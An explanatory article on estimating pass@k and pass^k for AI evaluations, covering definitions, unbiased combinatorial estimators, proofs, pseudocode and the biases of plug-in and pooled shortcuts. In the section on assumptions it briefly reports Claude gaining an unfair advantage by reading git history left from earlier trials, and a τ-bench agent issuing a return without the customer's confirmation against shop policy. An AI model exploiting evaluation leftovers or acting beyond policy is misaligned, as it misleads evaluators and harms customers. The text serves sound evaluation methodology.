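# Estimating pass@k and pass^k from few trials per task

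## What pass@k and pass^k measure

Pass@k and pass^k are two ways to score an AI system that attempts the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read aloud as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Evaluators need such scores because language models generate text partly at random, so the same system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

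In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs of the same coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, an automatically graded benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always choose the most likely next token (word fragment). In one pair of temperature-0 runs, the model's output matched for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

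### Definitions

A task is one problem in a benchmark, and N is the number of tasks. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, which a grader (usually a program) marks as a success or a failure. An evaluator runs n trials on a task, and c of them succeed. The evaluator wants to estimate results for k attempts, where k can differ from n. For example, someone can run 10 trials per task and estimate results for 5 attempts.

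The success probability p is the chance that one trial of this system succeeds on this task. It can't be observed directly, only estimated from the counts. Seven successes in ten trials give an observed rate c/n of 0.7, but a p of 0.55 or 0.85 could easily have produced the same count.

If the trials are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k. For one task, then:

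- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%.

To score a benchmark, the evaluator computes the metric for each task and averages it over the N tasks. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to p, so pass@1 and pass^1 both equal the benchmark's mean accuracy. The two metrics differ only when k is 2 or more.

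### Where the metrics come from

Both metrics started out in settings where a program could check whether an attempt had worked. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs and checked them against test cases. It reports the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials. The best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials. The system tried candidate programs from the most to the least probable, and the better versions used compiler errors to decide what to try next, so the trials were not repeated draws of the same kind.

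*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the modern form of pass@k. The paper credited Kulal's group with the metric but applied it to separate random samples from a model. The model, Codex, wrote Python functions for 164 hand-written problems, and unit tests checked each function. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

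Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They argued that pass@k measures the discovery of solutions, whereas customer service needs reliability and consistency. For example, an agent that refunds the right item in only one conversation out of eight is of little use to most customers.

### Who can check the results

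The choice between the metrics depends largely on what happens to a failed attempt. Pass@k suits a user who can easily recognise a success and discard the other attempts. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an "oracle" that knows the unit tests. It therefore fits a programmer with a good test suite, which is something close to that oracle, better than one who wants a single autocomplete suggestion.

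The results for Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, show how much the oracle contributes. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the unit tests to choose among them. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, as assigned by the model itself, gave 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated sampling therefore needed a checker, so pass@100 does not measure the performance that a user without one will get.

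Pass^k is for cases where every attempt takes effect, either because nobody checks the result before it reaches a customer or a database, or because a mistake is hard to undo. Mean accuracy is a better measure for a user who cannot check results but needs only one attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats single-attempt success as the central measure of practical performance for roughly this reason, since users want the task done without having to ask again.

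### Why the average over tasks matters

Once k exceeds 1, mean accuracy does not determine pass@k or pass^k, because both also depend on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The three invented benchmarks below all have a mean accuracy of 0.5.

| Success probabilities | Mean accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| Half the tasks have p = 0.9, half p = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6719 | 0.3281 |
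| Half the tasks have p = 1, half p = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, every attempt has an independent 0.5 chance of success. Four attempts all fail with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so pass@4 is 0.9375. They all succeed with the same probability, so pass^4 is 0.0625. In the bottom row, the system always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, so pass@4 and pass^4 are both 0.5. Any other spread of per-task success rates with the same mean gives values between these two extremes.

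Real benchmarks also fall between them. For DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the model's success probability p were 0.344 on every task, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The model is far more consistent on individual tasks than its mean accuracy suggests, and it gains far less from retries.

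As k grows, a benchmark's pass@k levels off at the share of tasks with p above zero, and its pass^k at the share with p equal to one. Anthropic describes the two metrics as approaching 100% and 0% by k = 10, which is about right for a single task with a middling p but not for every benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had a mean accuracy of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%, which would have been 0.03% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. Qwen3.8-27B's mean accuracy was about 15 points lower, at 51.70%, but its pass^20 was about 37 points lower, at 10.93%. Its pass@20 was 89.35%.

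Pass^k measures how reliably a system solves the *same* task k times, not k different tasks. For the benchmark in the table's bottom row, pass^4 is 0.5, but the chance that the system solves all of four tasks picked independently at random is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. Someone who wants to know how often an agent gets through a day of varied requests without an error needs the second kind of probability.

### What the formulas assume

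The formulas need trials on a given task to be independent, meaning the outcome of one trial does not change the chances of another. Data left over from earlier trials is a common cause of dependence. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials. Li and colleagues reset the database and open a new tool session for every attempt, because shared records or side effects would make pass@k unreliable.

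Trials that share a cause of failure aren't independent either. Suppose a task's p is 0.5 only because a server it needs is down on half of all days. Four trials on the same day then all succeed or all fail, so the chance that all four succeed is 0.5, not 0.0625. Such correlation makes pass^k higher and pass@k lower than the formulas give. The formulas also don't apply to a system that reads its own error message before trying again, or to the guided search in SPoC. Such a system's success rate within k tries may well be higher than pass@k, but it is a different quantity.

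A second requirement is that p stays constant from trial to trial. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally that pass rates seemed to drift with the time of day, probably because Anthropic's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic. Anthropic had not formally measured the effect, but it is a reason to be wary of pooling trials run on different days or under different loads as if p were constant.

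Each trial needs a correct pass-or-fail grade. Many tasks have several parts, so someone has to decide what counts as success. Li and colleagues pass a trial only if all its checks pass, and a looser rule would give a higher p for the same behaviour. Graders also wrongly pass some trials and wrongly fail others. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks on a τ-bench task after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the model scored 95%.

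The effect of grading errors on pass@k and pass^k grows with k. If a grader randomly fails 2% of correct trials, a perfect agent has a measured pass^20 of about 67%. If it randomly passes 2% of failed trials, an agent that always fails has a measured pass@20 of about 33%.

Finally, p can change with any part of the set-up, including the prompt, tools, time limit, hardware and sampling settings, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same surrounding software on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, which test command-line work, and varied only the computing resources. Results under the tightest and most generous allowances differed by 6 percentage points. Part of the gap came from fewer crashes, but generous memory also let the agent use approaches that were impossible with less. Time limits also made a difference in some configurations.

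Temperature can matter even more. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, running in their own minimal agent software, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8, since varied samples help when only one has to work. A developer who reports each metric at its own best temperature is therefore describing two set-ups with different p values.

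### The target, and how an estimate can miss it

"The system's pass@k" can mean two things. The fixed-benchmark target is the true score on exactly these N tasks, which an evaluator would get from unlimited trials on each. The task-population target is the true score on the wider set of tasks that the benchmark represents, such as all customer requests of a certain kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for accuracy, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", in *New Report*, a page summarising *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). Two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the population, because the population comparison adds uncertainty about tasks that nobody ran.

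An estimate can differ from the true value because of bias or random variation. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, the bias would be the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and the standard error would be how far the estimates typically fall from their own average. Always reporting 0.5, regardless of the data, would give a standard error of zero and usually a large bias.

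Unbiased estimates with high variance are more common in practice. Suppose a task has p = 0.5, and we run four trials and record 1 if all four succeed and 0 otherwise. Over many repetitions the record averages 0.0625, the true pass^4, so it is unbiased. But a single record has a standard error of 0.24, about four times the true value. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to 0.024. Chen and colleagues objected to computing pass@k from only k samples because of this high variance, and both they and Yao and colleagues use unbiased formulas that draw on all n trials. Adding tasks reduces the standard error but not the bias of a badly chosen formula, so a large benchmark can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

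The standard error also depends on the target. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The estimated mean accuracy was 0.48. Its standard error was about 0.02 from trial noise alone, and about 0.07 when the choice of tasks was included. More trials per task would reduce the first figure towards zero, but reducing the second below a certain level would require more tasks.

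Those tasks also have to resemble the population. In another of their examples, the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the population's tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for a mean of 0.35. A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind has a true mean accuracy of 0.5. That is correct for the fixed benchmark but 0.15 too high for the population, and running more trials doesn't change the difference.

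## Computing both metrics when each task has at least k trials

An evaluator who has run n trials on a task can estimate pass@k and pass^k without bias for any k up to n. The formulas use C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, C(5, 2) is 10, because five trials form ten different pairs. With c successes among the n trials, the estimates are:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
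- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues published the pass@k formula, and Yao and colleagues added the one for pass^k. Statisticians would call both formulas combinatorial estimators because they count groups of k trials.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times and succeeds only on trials 1 and 2. Of the ten possible pairs of trials, three contain only failures and seven contain at least one success, so the pass@2 estimate is 0.7. Only the pair of trials 1 and 2 contains two successes, so the pass^2 estimate is 0.1. Five trials also form ten groups of three. Only the group of trials 3, 4 and 5 lacks a success, so the pass@3 estimate is 0.9. No group contains three successes, so the pass^3 estimate is 0.

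The formulas count these groups without listing them. C(n − c, k) is the number of groups that contain only failures. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this number divided by C(n, k) as the probability that a random group of k trials avoids every success. If fewer than k trials failed, no group can contain only failures, so C(n − c, k) is 0 and the pass@k estimate is 1. Similarly, if fewer than k trials succeeded, the pass^k estimate is 0.

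With five trials, the possible estimates for k = 2 and k = 3 are:

| Successes (c) | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"At least one success" is the opposite of "all failures", so pass@k equals 1 minus pass^k with the labels "success" and "failure" swapped. The pass@k estimate for c successes therefore equals 1 minus the pass^k estimate for n − c successes. In the table, for example, pass@2 with two successes is 0.7, and pass^2 with three successes is 0.3. Because of this relation, a proof or piece of code for one metric also covers the other.

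The estimate for a single task can be 0 or 1 even when the true value is not. Two successes in five trials give a pass^3 estimate of 0, but an agent with p = 0.4 has a true pass^3 of 0.064. Milletarì and Kundu similarly warn that a task with no successes has a pass@k estimate of 0 for every k the formula allows, even though p may be above zero.

### Why the estimates are unbiased

The proof that the pass^k estimate averages out to the true value over repeated evaluations takes three steps.

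1. Choose a group of k trials before seeing any results, such as the first k. These are k independent trials, so they all succeed with probability p^k. Give the group a score of 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise. Over repeated evaluations, this score averages p^k.
2. The same is true of every other group of k trials, because nothing in step 1 depended on which trials were in the group.
3. The estimator is the average of the scores of all C(n, k) groups. Each score has a mean of p^k, so their average also has a mean of p^k.

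The groups overlap, so their scores are not independent. For example, if trial 1 fails, every group containing it scores 0. This dependence affects the variance of the estimate but not step 3, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are dependent.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the pass@k result with this kind of argument in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Chen and colleagues gave a more algebraic proof. They multiplied the estimate for each possible c by the probability of that c and showed that the products sum to 1 − (1 − p)^k.

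The table allows a numerical check of both estimators. If p = 0.5, five trials give 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 successes with probabilities of 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. Weighting the pass^2 column by these probabilities gives (10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 1) / 32 = 0.25, which equals the true pass^2 of 0.5². The same calculation for the pass@2 column gives 0.75, which equals the true pass@2 of 1 − 0.5².

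Step 1 fails if the trials share a cause of failure, such as the server outages in the earlier example, which occur on half of all days. If the evaluator runs all n trials on one day, the pass^k estimate is 1 if the server is up and 0 if it is down. The true value for attempts on k different days with independent outages is 0.5^k, which no formula can recover from one day's counts.

### Why no other function of c is unbiased

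Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, where the U stands for "unbiased". *On Differentially Private U Statistics* (2024) defines it in general as the average of a function of k observations, called the kernel, over all k-element subsets of the sample. The kernel for pass^k is 1 if all k trials succeed and 0 otherwise, and the kernel for pass@k is 1 if at least one trial succeeds and 0 otherwise.

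Other kernels work too, which is useful when a grader gives partial credit. Walder and Karkhanis use the highest score in each group of k as the kernel, to estimate the expected best score from k attempts. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and weight the score in position i by C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which it is the highest. With n = 5 and k = 2, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For the scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.7, the same as the pass@2 estimate above.

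For pass/fail grades, the combinatorial estimator is the only function of c that is unbiased for every p. To see why, suppose two different functions of c were both unbiased for pass^k, and let d(c) be the difference between them. Both have a mean of p^k, so d(c) has a mean of zero whatever p is:

Σ d(c) · C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c) = 0, summing over c from 0 to n.

Divide both sides by (1 − p)^n and write x for p / (1 − p). The equation becomes

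Σ d(c) · C(n, c) · x^c = 0 for every positive x.

The left side is now a polynomial in x. A polynomial can equal zero at every positive x only if all its coefficients are zero. C(n, c) is never zero, so d(c) must be zero for every c, which means the two functions are the same.

Estimators other than the combinatorial one can also be unbiased if they use the order of the trials. For example, an evaluator could record whether the first k trials all succeeded and ignore the rest. But this wastes data, and *On Differentially Private U Statistics* notes that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the U-statistic. Work on when unbiased estimators exist, and whether they are unique, goes back to Paul Halmos in the 1940s, according to *Total variation distance between stochastic polynomials and invariance principles* (2017).

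Every other formula based on c is therefore biased for at least some values of p. This includes the plug-in estimator, which replaces p with c/n, and any Bayesian estimate that pulls extreme results towards the middle. Lower variance can justify some bias, but anyone who uses such a formula should know that it is biased.

### Why k cannot exceed n

No unbiased estimate of either metric exists for a task with fewer than k trials. In the simplest case, an evaluator runs one trial to estimate pass^2 and reports some number a if the trial fails and some number b if it succeeds. If the task's success probability is p, the average report is a(1 − p) + bp. This is a straight line in p, whereas the true value, p², is a curve. A line can cross that curve at two values of p at most, so the average report is wrong at all other values, whatever a and b are.

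The same argument works in general. The probability of c successes in n trials is C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c), a polynomial in p of degree n. The mean of any function of c is a weighted sum of these polynomials, so its degree is at most n. The targets p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k both have degree k. If k is larger than n, the mean cannot equal either target for every p between 0 and 1, because two polynomials that agree on that whole interval must be identical.

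Walder and Karkhanis derive this limit from a theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1950. Under that theorem, a function of p has an unbiased estimate from n independent success-or-failure trials if and only if the function is a polynomial of degree n or less. The limit still holds if the estimate uses the order of the results, because the probability of any particular sequence of successes and failures is also a polynomial of degree n.

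Adding tasks to a fixed benchmark does not make an unbiased estimate possible when k exceeds n, the number of trials per task. The expected value of any estimate computed from the success counts is a polynomial of degree at most n in each task's success probability p, while the true score has degree k. Estimating either metric for k above n therefore requires an additional assumption, such as a model of how p varies across tasks.

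### Code

Evaluators rarely compute the formulas exactly as written, because the numbers can get very large. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58, and the factorial of 200 is too large for standard double-precision arithmetic. Chen and colleagues recommend cancelling common factors and multiplying the remaining terms one at a time. For pass^k this gives

C(c, k) / C(n, k) = c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

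Each factor is the probability that the next trial is a success, given that all earlier ones were, when k of the n trials are drawn at random one at a time without replacement. The first is a success with probability c/n. If it is, c − 1 successes remain among n − 1 trials, so the second factor is (c − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. With two successes in five trials, the pass^2 estimate is 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.1.

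The mirror relation means that one function can handle both metrics:

```
pass_hat_k(n, c, k):
    stop with an error unless 1 <= k <= n and 0 <= c <= n
    if c < k: return 0
    result = 1
    for i from 0 to k - 1:
        result = result * (c - i) / (n - i)
    return result

pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    return 1 - pass_hat_k(n, n - c, k)

benchmark score = average of the per-task results
```

Published code often looks different but gives the same answers. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of hardware-design tasks, includes a version for pass@k that multiplies c factors instead of k. The factors are 1 − k/i, for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the running example they are 1 − 2/4 and 1 − 2/5, whose product is 0.3, so pass@2 is again 0.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the logarithms of k factors, which also avoids huge numbers. That version needs a separate check for tasks with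 fewer than k failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The HLS-Eval function begins by returning 1 if n − c is less than k. This is correct as long as k is no larger than n, but if k is larger, the condition holds for every task. For example, the function returns a pass@10 of 1 for a task that failed all five of its trials. The error check at the start of the pseudocode prevents this.

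One set of n trials per task is enough to estimate both metrics for every k up to n. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests generating 200 samples once and using them for pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. Because the estimates for different k then come from the same samples, their errors are correlated, and a smooth curve of pass@k against k does not show that the estimates are precise.

The guide's example also shows how easily the formulas get mixed up. For 50 successes in 200 trials, it gives a pass@10 of about 0.94, which matches the plug-in value (0.944) rather than the combinatorial one (0.948). The difference hardly matters with 200 trials, but it can be large with few.

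### Combining tasks

The evaluator should estimate the metric for each task first and then average over tasks. Adding up the successes from all tasks and applying the formula once gives a different and usually wrong answer.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks with five trials each, and the agent succeeds every time on one and fails every time on the other. The per-task estimates are 1 and 0 for both pass^2 and pass@2, so each metric averages 0.5. Pooling the trials gives 5 successes in 10, which changes the pass^2 estimate to C(5, 2) / C(10, 2) = 10/45, or about 0.22, and the pass@2 estimate to about 0.78. The pooled estimates are wrong because both metrics measure repeated trials of the same task, and 25 of the 45 pairs combine trials of different tasks.

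Tasks can have different numbers of trials. Each task's estimate is unbiased as long as its number of trials, n, is at least k, so the average over tasks is unbiased too. The average should normally weight tasks equally. Weighting them by number of trials would change the quantity being estimated, because tasks that were run more often would count for more.

If some tasks have fewer than k trials, the safest options are to run more trials or report a smaller k. Dropping those tasks changes the benchmark and can inflate the system's scores, since long and difficult tasks often exhaust the time or money budget.

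The number of trials must not depend on their results. Suppose an evaluator runs a second trial only if the first fails, and the agent's true success rate p is 0.5. Half the time, the first trial succeeds and the observed rate is 1. A quarter of the time, the agent fails and then succeeds, for a rate of 0.5. Otherwise it fails twice, for a rate of 0. The average is 0.625, so even the pass@1 estimate is too high. Rerunning only the tasks with low scores and keeping the better result also inflates the estimate.

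### Crashes and timeouts

Both formulas count every trial as a success or a failure, so an evaluator has to decide how to treat trials that never finished. The choice can change the estimates a lot. Suppose one of the three failures in the running example was really a crash. Counting it as a failure keeps n at 5, with a pass@2 of 0.7 and a pass^2 of 0.1. Removing it leaves two successes in four trials, and the estimates rise to 0.83 and 0.17.

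How to count a trial that didn't finish depends on what the metric is meant to describe. If the agent ran out of time under a limit that is part of the set-up, the trial is a failure, because a user with the same limit would have received nothing. If the evaluator's network went down, the trial provides little evidence about the agent, and it is reasonable to run a replacement. Replacing the trial is better than deleting it because it keeps n the same, while deleting it can leave a task with fewer than k trials.

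Many crashes fall between these cases. An agent that starts a program that uses a lot of memory may crash its container more often on attempts that were going badly anyway. Removing or replacing such crashes gives the success rate among trials that didn't crash, which may be well above the rate that users experience. So it's best to write the rule for handling crashes before seeing any results, and to report how many trials it affected. If many cases are unclear, computing the score both ways shows how much it depends on the rule.

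### How many trials evaluators run

Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials on each of their 164 problems, or 32,800 programs for each model and setting, to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Short Python functions took little compute to generate and test, and some problems needed that many attempts. In one of their examples, Codex had a success probability of 0.005 per trial, so its true pass@100 was about 39%. On average, 200 trials of such a problem produce one success. The pass@k estimate is k/n, here 0.5, if exactly one trial succeeds, and 0 if none do.

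The number of trials per problem varies widely across recent papers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses 20 for checks during training and 128 for more thorough evaluations. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 128 on three sets of competition mathematics problems and 16 on two larger sets of mathematics and coding problems. They argue that measuring how much a method can solve takes a large k when the problems are few and very hard, but that k = 16 gives good estimates on 500 moderately difficult problems.

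In both cases Yang and colleagues report pass@k with k equal to n. The only group of k trials is then the whole set, so the combinatorial formula gives 1 if any trial succeeded and 0 otherwise. The estimate is still unbiased, but it loses the benefit of averaging over many groups. Two of their competition sets have only 30 problems each, so one lucky success on an otherwise unsolved problem raises pass@128 by 3.3 percentage points.

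*SALT* (2026) uses eight trials per problem and reports results up to pass@8. To make the results more stable, it repeats the whole validation five times and averages the scores. If the model and settings are the same each time, this amounts to 40 trials per problem, and it is better to pool them all in the combinatorial formula. Suppose a problem has five successes in those 40 trials. The average of the five pass@8 scores is 0.2 if all the successes fall in the same batch of eight, and 1 if there is one in each batch. The pooled estimate is 0.69 in both cases, because it averages over all 76.9 million possible groups of eight trials instead of five of them.

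## Shortcut formulas and the direction of their bias

Many evaluators use a simpler formula than the combinatorial estimator, either because they have fewer than k trials per task or because the two look equivalent. Most of these shortcuts are biased in a predictable direction, so a reader who knows which one was used can usually tell whether a score is too high or too low.

### Putting the observed rate into the formula

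The plug-in estimator uses the observed rate c/n in place of p:

- pass@k: 1 − (1 − c/n)^k
- pass^k: (c/n)^k

On average, it understates pass@k and overstates pass^k whenever k is at least 2 and p is strictly between 0 and 1.

Both formulas are biased because they are nonlinear in c/n, which is a noisy estimate of p. Suppose p is 0.9, so the true pass^5 is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and the observed rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, which averages to the correct 0.9. The plug-in estimates are then 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and 1⁵ = 1, which average 0.664. This is too high because p⁵ gets steeper as p rises, so an observed rate that is 0.1 too high adds 0.41 to the estimate, while one that is 0.1 too low subtracts only 0.26.

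This result is a special case of Jensen's inequality. A curve's average value over a noisy input is higher than its value at the average input if the curve bends upwards, as p^k does, and lower if it bends downwards, as 1 − (1 − p)^k does. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses the inequality to derive both directions of the bias.

The errors can be large with real binomial counts. For p = 0.9 and n = 5, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 averages 0.704, while the true value is 0.590. The table shows the average plug-in estimate of pass@10 for a task with p = 0.1, where the true value is 0.651.

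| Trials (n) | Average plug-in pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.374 |
| 10 | 0.494 |
| 20 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 0.617 |

The same system therefore seems to improve by 24 percentage points when the evaluator runs 50 trials instead of 5. Chen and colleagues warned about this effect. They plotted the plug-in and combinatorial estimators and found that the plug-in fell well short of the true pass@k, and that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k.

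For k = 2, the size of the bias has an exact formula. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the variance of c/n is p(1 − p)/n. The plug-in pass^2 is therefore too high by p(1 − p)/n on average, and the plug-in pass@2 is too low by the same amount. For larger k and a large n, the pass^k bias is roughly

k(k − 1)/2 × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p) / n.

Swapping p and 1 − p gives the approximate shortfall in pass@k. For the last row of the table, this is 45 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 / 50, or 0.035, close to the actual gap of 0.034. Because of the factor of 45, even 50 trials aren't enough to remove the bias at k = 10.

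The plug-in estimator is biased because it is equivalent to drawing k trials with replacement, which can count the same trial more than once. In the earlier task with two successes in five trials, there are 25 ordered ways to draw two trials with replacement. Four of them contain only successes, which gives the plug-in pass^2 of 0.16. Two of those four count one successful trial twice. Excluding all five draws that repeat a trial leaves 20, of which 2 contain only successes, and this gives the combinatorial estimate of 0.1. For any k up to n, the plug-in pass^k is never below the combinatorial estimate from the same counts, and the plug-in pass@k is never above it.

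The difference matters most when k is close to n. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark of business tasks has 20 trials per task, give both formulas for pass^k. At k = 20, a task with 19 successes scores 0.36 with the plug-in formula and 0 with the combinatorial one, so a reader needs to know which formula produced a score.

The plug-in estimator often has lower variance than the combinatorial one, so evaluators who reject it for high variance do so for the wrong reason. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models with partly solved problems, makes this mistake when it objects to the "excessive variance" of what it calls the "direct calculation formula". With p = 0.9 and n = k = 5, the standard error for one task is 0.36 for the plug-in estimator and 0.49 for the combinatorial one. But as Milletarì and Kundu point out, a smaller standard error does not make an estimate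 more accurate. Over 100 such tasks, the standard errors fall to 0.036 and 0.049, but the plug-in estimate is still 0.113 too high on average.

### The plug-in estimator when k exceeds n

The plug-in formula gives an answer for any k, even when trials are scarce, but that answer can be almost meaningless when k is much larger than n. A task with five successes in five trials has a plug-in pass^k of 1 for every k, including k = 60. If the task's p is 0.9, it will succeed in all five trials 59% of the time, but its true pass^60 is only 0.002.

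As k grows, the plug-in pass^k for a benchmark falls towards the share of tasks solved on all n trials, which is the combinatorial estimate of pass^n. The plug-in pass@k rises towards the share solved at least once, which is the combinatorial estimate of pass@n. With five trials per task, a plug-in pass^60 is therefore close to the combinatorial estimate of pass^5.

Tironi and colleagues measured the resulting errors on real data. They used 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, mostly competition mathematics, with 80 recorded trials per task. They compared plug-in estimates from small subsets of the trials with combinatorial estimates from all 80. Besides pass^k, they estimated the average of pass@1 through pass@k.

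With five trials per task and k = 60, the error averaged over the two metrics was between 12.9 and 14.8 percentage points in each of Tironi and colleagues' three collections. One collection had 3,600 science questions, so random variation could contribute roughly a point at most, and nearly all of the collection's 13.7-point error must be bias. With ten trials per task, the error was 12.0 points for pass^60 and 5.1 for the average of pass@1 to pass@60. Errors were much smaller, between about 0.7 and 1.9 points, when k was no larger than the number of trials. Tironi and colleagues recommend the combinatorial estimator in that case, and a fitted model of how p varies across tasks when k is larger.

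### Putting the benchmark's mean into the formula

The pooled estimator uses the mean success rate of the whole benchmark, m, to estimate pass@k as 1 − (1 − m)^k and pass^k as m^k. This treats all tasks as equally hard. If they aren't, the pooled estimator overstates pass@k and understates pass^k, while the plug-in estimator errs in the opposite direction on both.

Jensen's inequality explains this bias too, but here it applies to real differences between tasks. For k = 2, the true pass^2 of a benchmark is m² plus the variance of p across tasks, and the pooled estimator leaves out the variance. If half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, m² is 0.25 and the variance is 0.16, so the true pass^2 is 0.41, but the pooled estimate is about 0.25.

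Pooling can produce very large errors on real benchmarks. Based on the earlier figures for DeepSWE-preview, it would overstate pass@5 by 35 percentage points. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a mean accuracy of 63.5% in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. Pooling gives it a pass@5 of 99.4% and a pass^5 of 10.3%, while their per-task estimates were 76.2% and 49.1%.

*PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024) tested models on 185 programming problems, with 20 samples per problem. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 12.4% and a pass@10 of 33.1%. Applying the pooled formula to that pass@1 would give a pass@10 of 73.5%.

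Collecting more trials or more tasks won't remove this bias, because the tasks will still differ in difficulty. Only the per-task averaging described earlier removes it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) is a good example of clear reporting, since it states that the estimator was applied to individual tasks without first pooling all completions.

### How the two errors can cancel

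The plug-in estimator counts all of the spread in observed rates across tasks as real, although some of it is noise from having few trials. The pooled estimator leaves out the spread altogether. On a benchmark with many tasks, the true score therefore lies between the average results of the two methods.

In the benchmark above, p is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the other half. With five trials per task, the plug-in estimate of pass^4 averages 0.369 and the pooled estimate is about 0.063, while the true value is 0.328. For pass@4, the plug-in estimate averages 0.631 and the pooled estimate is about 0.938, while the true value is 0.672.

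An evaluator can make both errors at once by grouping tasks into categories and putting each category's observed success rate into the formula. Suppose every category has one task with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.5, and each task gets two trials. The true pass^2 is the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is 0.53. Ignoring the difference between the two tasks lowers the estimate by 0.04, and noise in the category's rate, which comes from only four trials, raises it by an average of 0.0425. The errors nearly cancel, so the estimate averages 0.5325.

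This agreement is a coincidence that disappears with more data. With 20 trials per task, ten times as many, the noise adds only about 0.004 but the pooling error is still 0.04, so the estimate averages 0.494, which is further from the correct value. A shortcut that matched the correct value in one evaluation may therefore miss it in the next, even with the same tasks and the same system.

### Counting a task as solved if any trial succeeded

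A common scoring rule counts a task as solved if any of its n trials succeeded. The share of solved tasks is an unbiased estimate of pass@n, but it is misleading if the evaluator labels it pass@k for a smaller k or gives no k.

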